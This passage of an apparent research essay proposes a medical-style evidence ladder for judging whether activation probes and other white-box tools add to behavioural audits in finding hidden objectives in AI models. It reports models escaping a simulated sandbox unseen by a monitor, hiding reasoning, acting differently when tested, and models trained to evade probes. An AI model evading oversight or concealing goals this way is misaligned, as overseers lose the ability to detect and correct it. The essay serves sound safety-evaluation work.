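In case A, behavioural testing finds 80% of the hidden objectives. Adding the tool finds 10 more but raises 81 false alarms, so at a threshold of 10% the net benefit rises by only 0.001. In case B, behavioural testing finds 45%. Adding the tool finds 55 more and raises 36 false alarms, so the net benefit rises by 0.051. The auditors would see identical results in both cases, even though the tool is nearly worthless in case A and very valuable in case B.

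Both cases assume that the two methods make independent errors, both among flawed models and among sound ones. Even then there are five unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each method. Only three of the four counts are independent, because they add up to 1,000, so Ling and colleagues need outside information about at least two of the unknowns. If the errors may be correlated, there are seven unknowns, and Ling and colleagues need outside information about four.

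In audits, that information would probably come from model organisms. If behavioural testing caught 80% of planted flaws, the auditors would conclude they were in case A. But if planted flaws are easier to catch than real ones, they could actually be in case B. The spectrum bias would then have carried over into the new estimate.

The estimates can also be very uncertain. In one of Ling and colleagues' examples, with 1,000 simulated patients and good information about the first test, the estimated integrated discrimination improvement from the second test was 0.24, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.51.

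Adding a third method with independent errors would help, because it gives seven pieces of information for seven unknowns. So would testing a second population with a different prevalence, which gives six for six unknowns if the error rates are the same in both populations. But two probes that read the same activations are unlikely to make independent errors, and error rates may well differ between developers' models.

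A latent class model also estimates whatever makes the tests agree. If behavioural testing and a probe both react to political language, the latent class model may classify chatbots that talk a lot about politics as flawed. It will also tend to classify a chatbot as sound if no method can detect its hidden objective. Latent class methods therefore can't show that a white-box tool detects hidden objectives, only what follows from a set of assumptions about the tests.

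### Probes after a model update

A measured gain can also go out of date. Developers often change a model after release, and a probe trained on the earlier version may no longer work on the new one. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models in up to 12 ways, and retested the unchanged probes. The updates included quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, and LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights.

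| Update | Tests where the AUC fell by at least 0.05 | Tests where the AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three kinds | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA with the extra weights merged in | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The type of probe mattered too. The AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for probes that detect personal data, but in only 8% for probes that predict refusals. A small fall in AUC could also hide a larger loss in detection at a low false positive rate. Probes for high-stakes requests lost a median of only 0.014 in AUC, but their true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of nearly 12 percentage points.

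The information was usually still in the activations, and new probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that realigns the activations without new labelled examples, and it worked in all 111 cases that needed fixing. Probes therefore seem easy to maintain if someone checks them after each round of fine-tuning. The study covers only two fairly small models and doesn't compare the probes with text monitors, so it shows how the probes' accuracy changed but not their incremental value.

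### Weaker evidence from behaviour

The behavioural baseline can also change. Developers typically use text monitors on AI agents, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). These monitors work less well if models write down less of their reasoning or behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

At first the concern was mostly a prediction. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that written reasoning gives a useful view of a model's intentions but that the opportunity may be fragile. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI found that most models were reasonably easy to monitor and that reinforcement learning did not make monitoring materially harder. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to set out how oversight might get worse.

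More direct evidence was available by December 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Lindsey notes that OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of the institute's figures. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models leave content out without being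 told to.

In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards turned off.

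Models that recognise tests are a separate problem. Apollo Research (2026) argues that this could directly undermine an evaluation's value, because a model may hide tendencies it would show in real use. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. The earlier audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also consistent with the argument, since misaligned behaviour appeared only after researchers suppressed the model's sense of being tested.

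If behavioural testing gets worse, the same white-box tool will add more, as in the earlier worked example with a strong and a weak baseline, provided the tool works equally well on newer models. A model that reasons without writing must do more of that reasoning in its activations, and current tools may not be able to read it there. The institute's figures cover only behavioural testing and Duan's cover only the probes, so neither set shows whether the gain is growing. To find out, someone would have to repeat the same comparison, with and without white-box access, on several generations of models.

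## What evidence should be required before a gain is claimed?

Medical researchers broadly agree on the sequence of studies a new test should pass before doctors rely on it, though many tests never complete it. Evaluators could adapt this sequence to white-box tools.

### Medicine's phases and reporting rules

*Phases of Biomarker Development for Early Detection of Cancer* (Pepe, Etzioni and colleagues, 2001) divides the development of a screening test into five phases.

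| Phase | Main question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploration | What differs between tumours and other tissue? | Tissue from people with and without cancer |
| 2. Clinical test | Can a practical test, such as a blood test, tell the two groups apart? | People with diagnosed cancer and people without it |
| 3. Stored samples | Could the test have found cancers before doctors did? | Samples taken from healthy people, some of whom later developed cancer |
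| 4. Screening | How many cancers and false alarms does the test produce in practice? | People screened now, with follow-up of positive results |
| 5. Cancer control | Does screening reduce deaths? | Ideally a randomised trial |

A good result in one phase can shrink in the next. At a false positive rate of 5%, the blood test for prostate-specific antigen detected about 80% of prostate cancers at the time of diagnosis, which is the only figure a phase 2 study would have reported. It detected about 60% two years before diagnosis and 40% four years before.

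*Criteria for evaluation of novel markers of cardiovascular risk* (Hlatky, Greenland and colleagues, 2009), published by the American Heart Association, sets out similar criteria for heart markers. *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action* (Petroaie, Cosovanu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the sequence. Researchers first show proof of concept and validate the marker in independent populations. They then have to show that it adds information to standard markers, changes treatment and outcomes, and is cost-effective. In the cancer phases, comparing markers is only a secondary aim.

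The association updated its criteria in February 2026. In *Criteria to Assess the Predictive and Clinical Utility of Novel Models*, Khan, Greenland and colleagues (2026) tell researchers to choose the baseline early and to make it the most up-to-date or widely accepted prediction model. If none exists, researchers should enter risk factors such as blood pressure as exact measurements, because reducing them to categories can understate what they contribute. Reducing a behavioural audit to "pass" or "fail" weakens the baseline in the same way.

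Petroaie and colleagues report that most marker studies stop at the incremental value stage and few reach a randomised trial. They cite a review of 363 models for predicting cardiovascular disease, only 36% of which had been externally validated, meaning tested on data from outside the original study.

A study design from 2008 called PRoBE suits the third phase. EDRN's *Five-Phase Approach and Prospective specimen collection, Retrospective Blinded Evaluation Study Design*, from the US research network for early cancer detection, presents it together with the phases. It works as follows:

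1. Researchers enrol people from the population that would take the test, and store their samples before anyone knows who will develop the disease.
2. Once the outcomes are known, they randomly select some people who developed the disease and some who didn't.
3. A laboratory runs a fixed version of the test on the stored samples without knowing which group each came from.

Since the researchers collect every sample the same way, the test can't succeed by detecting differences in handling. The ovarian cancer panels described earlier failed in a study much like this.

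Reporting rules help readers judge such studies. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Under these rules, researchers should state whether the test will replace an existing one, be added to it or decide who gets further tests. They should also report whether they set the cut-off in advance, what the people reading the results knew, and where they registered the study. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items for prediction models, including those built with machine learning. It covers the reasoning behind the sample size, confidence intervals, and whether others can obtain the data and code.

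Neither of these lists requires a comparison with a baseline, although Bossuyt and colleagues note that the accuracy gained by combining tests can be more informative than the accuracy of one test. Collins and colleagues also say that their list does not measure a study's quality, so a fully reported study can still have a poor design. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 ultrasound studies reported an average of only 19.7 of the 30 STARD items.

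### A proposed ladder for white-box tools

Gao defines three levels of evidence for activation monitors. At the lowest level, a probe ranks new cases well. At the middle level, it improves on a competitive monitor that sees the same information at the same moment. At the highest level, it works as an alarm with a threshold fixed in advance. Of the four settings in which Gao tested monitors, two reached the middle level, two reached only the lowest, and none reached the highest.

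The longer ladder below is a proposal. It combines Gao's levels with the medical criteria and extends them to audits of whole models.

| Step | Design | Comparison | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separates known cases | Put flawed and sound models through the same training steps, and score models not used to build the tool | Chance | About 30 of each, from several base models |
| 2. Works blind on unseen flaws | Fix the tool and its cut-off, then have a separate team supply the models and keep the answers | Minimum TPR and maximum FPR set in advance | 20 to 50 kinds of flaw, and at least 59 independent sound models for an FPR of 5% |
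| 3. Adds to a strong baseline | Audit the same models with and without the tool | The best behavioural audit at the same budget | About 155 independent flawed models for a gain of 10 points, or 57 for 20 points |
| 4. Improves net benefit | Choose a threshold from the harms involved, and calculate for several prevalences | The baseline, investigating every model, and investigating none | Hundreds of sound models if the flaw is common, thousands if it is rare |
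| 5. Improves real decisions | Assign audits or monitored sessions at random to have the tool or not | Usual practice | Over a thousand models per group, or hundreds of thousands of sessions |
| 6. Justifies its cost | Record spending on access, security, staff and computation | The same money spent on behavioural testing | The costs and results of step 5 |

Testing on thirty models of each kind is enough to identify a useless tool, but it gives only a rough estimate of how well a good tool performs. If the measured AUC is 0.80, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.91.

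For the blind test, the number of kinds of flaw matters more than the number of models. If a tool finds 16 of 20 kinds, its true success rate could be from 56% to 94%. If it finds 40 of 50, the range narrows to 66–90%. The team that supplies the models should include kinds of flaw that the tool's developers have never worked with. Pepe and colleagues suggest setting the lowest acceptable true positive rate and the highest acceptable false positive rate before seeing the data, and an evaluator can do the same for this test.

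The comparison with a baseline should follow the fairness rules given earlier. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* describes QUADAS-C, a checklist for comparing tests. Its questions cover whether researchers gave both tests to the same patients or assigned them at random, and whether the people reading one result knew the other. An auditor who has seen a model's activations can't forget them, so the behavioural verdict should come first or from a separate run.

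A study would need a sample of 155 flaws to have an 80% chance of detecting a net gain of 10 percentage points, assuming that auditors find 15% of all the flaws only with the tool and 5% only without it. AuditBench has only 14 behaviours.

An evaluator should also avoid choosing sound models that match the flawed ones on behavioural results. Matching helps in early studies by removing irrelevant differences. But if every sound model has the same behavioural score as a flawed one, the behavioural baseline can't separate the groups, and almost any tool will seem to add a lot.

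Targets for net benefit can be set before an expensive study begins, as Bossuyt, Feng and colleagues do in *Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers* to derive target error rates for new markers. By the break-even formula given earlier, at a threshold of 10%, the TPR has to rise by more than one percentage point for each point added to the FPR if prevalence is 10%, and by more than 11 points if prevalence is 1%. The required number of sound models therefore grows sharply when the flaw is rare. If a tool adds false alarms on 5% of 300 sound models, the uncertainty in that rate is about 2.5 points either way, which is equivalent to 28 points of TPR at 1% prevalence.

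A trial of real decisions needs the largest sample. Suppose 4% of audited models reach users with a hidden objective and a tool would halve this. Researchers would need about 1,140 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more than any developer releases. Cancer researchers have a similar problem, since a trial has to observe about 650 deaths to detect a 20% fall in deaths from one cancer. Pepe and colleagues therefore suggest computer models of screening as an intermediate step, but insist that only a randomised trial is conclusive.

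Evaluators could use a mock release as the intermediate step. Teams would receive models with and without known flaws, and half the teams would have the tool. Each team would decide whether to release, delay or retrain. Monitoring is easier to test directly because there are so many sessions. If one session in 10,000 led to undetected harm and a monitor halved that rate, a trial would need about 470,000 sessions in each group.

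Cost is the last step in the ladder, but evaluators should make a rough estimate of it at the start. *The early economic evaluation of novel biomarkers to accelerate their translation* (de Graaf, Postmus and colleagues, 2018) recommends estimating a marker's likely impact early because many candidates fail. If behavioural audits miss a hidden objective in 4 of every 100 models, and finding one is worth $5 million, even a perfect tool is worth at most $200,000 per model. A tool can also be useful without finding more flaws, though. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) accepts that a new strategy can succeed by matching the current one at lower cost.

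### Evidence from models in use

Evaluators can learn something from released models even without knowing which ones have hidden objectives. Pepe and colleagues describe the same gap in cancer screening studies, where doctors can justify a biopsy only for people who test positive, so nobody knows how many cancers the test missed. Researchers can still calculate the share of everyone screened who test positive and have cancer, and the share who test positive and don't.

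Calculating net benefit requires only those two shares and a threshold. An evaluator could therefore estimate how much a tool adds on real models, without knowing the prevalence, by investigating every model that either method flags. In the previous section's invented example, 91 of the 1,000 models were flagged only by the white-box tool. Investigators would find hidden objectives in 10 of those 91 under one possible truth and in 55 under the other, so even a random sample of ten would usually show which was correct.

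This works only if an investigation can settle whether a model has a hidden objective. That might be possible when the tool gives a specific lead, such as a company the model favours, because the auditor can then test for that behaviour directly. A flag from a probe that gives only a score would be much harder to confirm.

Developers could also use a version of PRoBE, storing a copy of every model they audit together with the behavioural results. If a serious flaw were found months later, evaluators would mix the stored copy with copies of other models and run a fixed version of the tool on all of them, without knowing which was which. The result would show whether the tool could have given a warning that the original audit didn't. There would be few such cases, but their flaws would have arisen in ordinary training.

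### The ladder applied to one claim

Suppose a team announces, "Our tool finds hidden objectives with AUC 0.97." The tool is a probe, which the team tested on 30 models with planted hidden objectives and 30 without, all fine-tuned from one open model.

| Step | What the claim establishes | What it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known cases | Good separation, with a confidence interval of about 0.93 to 1.00 | Did both groups go through the same training steps? Did the team test on models it hadn't used to build the probe? |
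| 2. Unseen flaws | Nothing | Does the probe work on other objectives and other base models, with a fixed cut-off? |
| 3. Baseline | Nothing | What would a good behavioural audit have found in these 60 models? |
| 4. Net benefit | Nothing | How many false alarms does the probe raise, and how harmful are they compared with a miss? |
| 5. Decisions | Nothing | What would a developer do after a flag, and would that fix the model? |
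| 6. Cost | Nothing | What do access and labelled examples cost, and what else could the money buy? |

Such a high figure also calls for extra checks. Khan and colleagues warn that an AUC of 0.90 or more for predicting heart disease may indicate overfitting. The warning applies less strongly to detecting a flaw that is already present, but a probe can easily overfit to 60 models.

The claim is compatible with almost any incremental value. If behavioural testing reached an AUC of only 0.76 on the same models, and its scores were normally distributed and independent of the probe's, adding the probe would raise the AUC by about 0.22. If behavioural testing reached 0.99, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.81 within each group, the probe would add nothing. The second case is quite possible, because researchers often train model organisms until the flaw appears reliably.

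The claim also omits how useful a flag would be. If the scores follow normal curves, a cut-off with a 5% false positive rate would catch 84% of the flawed models. But if 1% of models had a hidden objective, only about one flag in seven would be correct.

The team's evidence would support a narrower claim. It could say that the probe separated 30 models with planted objectives from 30 sound ones, that all 60 came from one base model, and that the team had not compared the probe with behavioural testing. That would be a good reason to start the next study. *From Biomarker Measurement to Clinical Utility*, a 2026 review of six established medical markers, similarly says that early evidence may justify more development but doesn't prove that a test is useful.

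A claim should also name the use it applies to. Petroaie and colleagues score each marker for a specific patient group and decision, because a measurement that is decisive in one setting can be useless in another. Similarly, a probe that helps to block harmful actions would have to be evaluated again from step 1 if it were used to audit models before release.

### Who receives deeper access

The answers affect how much developers let outsiders see. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The four organisations that OpenAI began hosting in November each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently,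 but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Deep access of this kind includes much more than activations. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received non-public evidence from existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. If evaluators with employee-like access find more faults, the reason may be the documents and interviews rather than access to activations.

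Evaluators could separate the effects of different kinds of access by recording their conclusions after behavioural testing, again after reading documents and training data, and again after studying the activations. Some teams should spend the last stage on more behavioural tests instead, because auditors may find more just by having more time. Evaluators should also register the plan in advance, so that readers can tell if a developer has delayed or redacted a disappointing result.

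Outside access also creates security risks. METR reported two notable incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but an evaluator that held a frontier model's weights would be a more valuable target.

Different kinds of access could require different amounts of evidence. A tool that has passed a blind test on unseen flaws seems to justify temporary access, so that evaluators can compare it with a strong baseline. Routine access for audits should require a gain over that baseline and a net benefit. Lawmakers should have evidence that access improves decisions before they require every developer to open its models' internals, because such a law would also burden developers whose models are sound. Starting with temporary access lets evaluators gather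 evidence that they couldn't produce without it.

Developers' own claims should meet the same standard. If a safety report says that researchers examined a model's activations and found no hidden objective, readers can't tell how reassuring that is unless they know how often the same examination finds planted objectives that behavioural testing missed.

### Objections to the medical parallel

The required samples may look unrealistic. Medical researchers can enrol thousands of patients, but only a few developers build frontier models, and many model organisms come from the same few base models. Laboratories could pool their model organisms in a shared collection, much as cancer researchers share stored blood, and keep part of it secret for blind tests. This would help with the comparison against a baseline, but it wouldn't make a randomised trial of frontier releases possible. Where the sample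 is too small, researchers should make a narrower claim and report the wide confidence interval.

Unlike a tumour, a model might change in response to the test used to detect a problem. A developer could train a model until a probe no longer flags it, perhaps without intending to defeat the probe. A model could also learn about published tests from its training data. The blind test should therefore include some models that a separate team has trained to evade the tool, and evaluators should repeat the test for new generations of models. Behavioural tests need the same treatment, since models can learn to recognise them. Adaptation might weaken behavioural testing more than the white-box tool, in which case the tool's incremental value would rise.

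A harder objection to tests with planted flaws is that the most dangerous flaw may be of a kind nobody has thought to plant. Evaluators can test whether a tool generalises by using whole categories of flaw that were kept out of its development, but someone still has to think of those categories. Stored copies of models that later caused incidents would provide less predictable cases. In July 2026, METR outlined the questions that outside investigators should answer after such incidents and the access they might need. Investigators could also run white-box tools on the models involved. Even so, no result on known flaws can establish a detection rate for unknown ones, so a claim should list the kinds of flaw tested.

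Interpretability researchers might fairly object that AUC and net benefit measure only detection, while their tools also explain causes and suggest hypotheses. These other benefits can be measured too. Researchers could give the tool to half of a group of engineers and record how long each engineer takes to find a fix that works. They could also check whether further tests confirm more of an auditor's hypotheses than of those from a standard list of common flaws.

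An explanation needs separate evidence, because a good predictor is not always a cause. Petroaie and colleagues report that people with higher measured levels of C-reactive protein had more coronary heart disease, with a risk ratio of 1.33 per standard deviation. For genetically raised levels the ratio was 1.00, which suggests that the protein doesn't cause the disease. Doctors can still use it to identify people who would benefit from statins. A feature in a model's activations might likewise predict a behaviour reliably without causing it. To show that the feature causes the behaviour, a researcher would have to change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes, while checking for side effects.

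Strict standards could also deprive new methods of funding and attention. A tool might be obsolete before a long trial ended, and developers could use the lack of evidence as an excuse to refuse access. In *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence*, Jain, Goto and colleagues (2025) raise a related concern about health care, where AI is developing faster than traditional evaluation. They call for evaluation in proportion to risk.

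The proposed ladder can accommodate this because it limits only what researchers may claim. A team with a new idea needs only a few dozen models to show that the idea deserves more work. Pepe and colleagues likewise offer their phases as guidance and allow a test to skip some. A developer can also reasonably run a probe that takes little compute alongside its other monitors before anyone has proved a gain, as long as the probe doesn't replace an existing safeguard.
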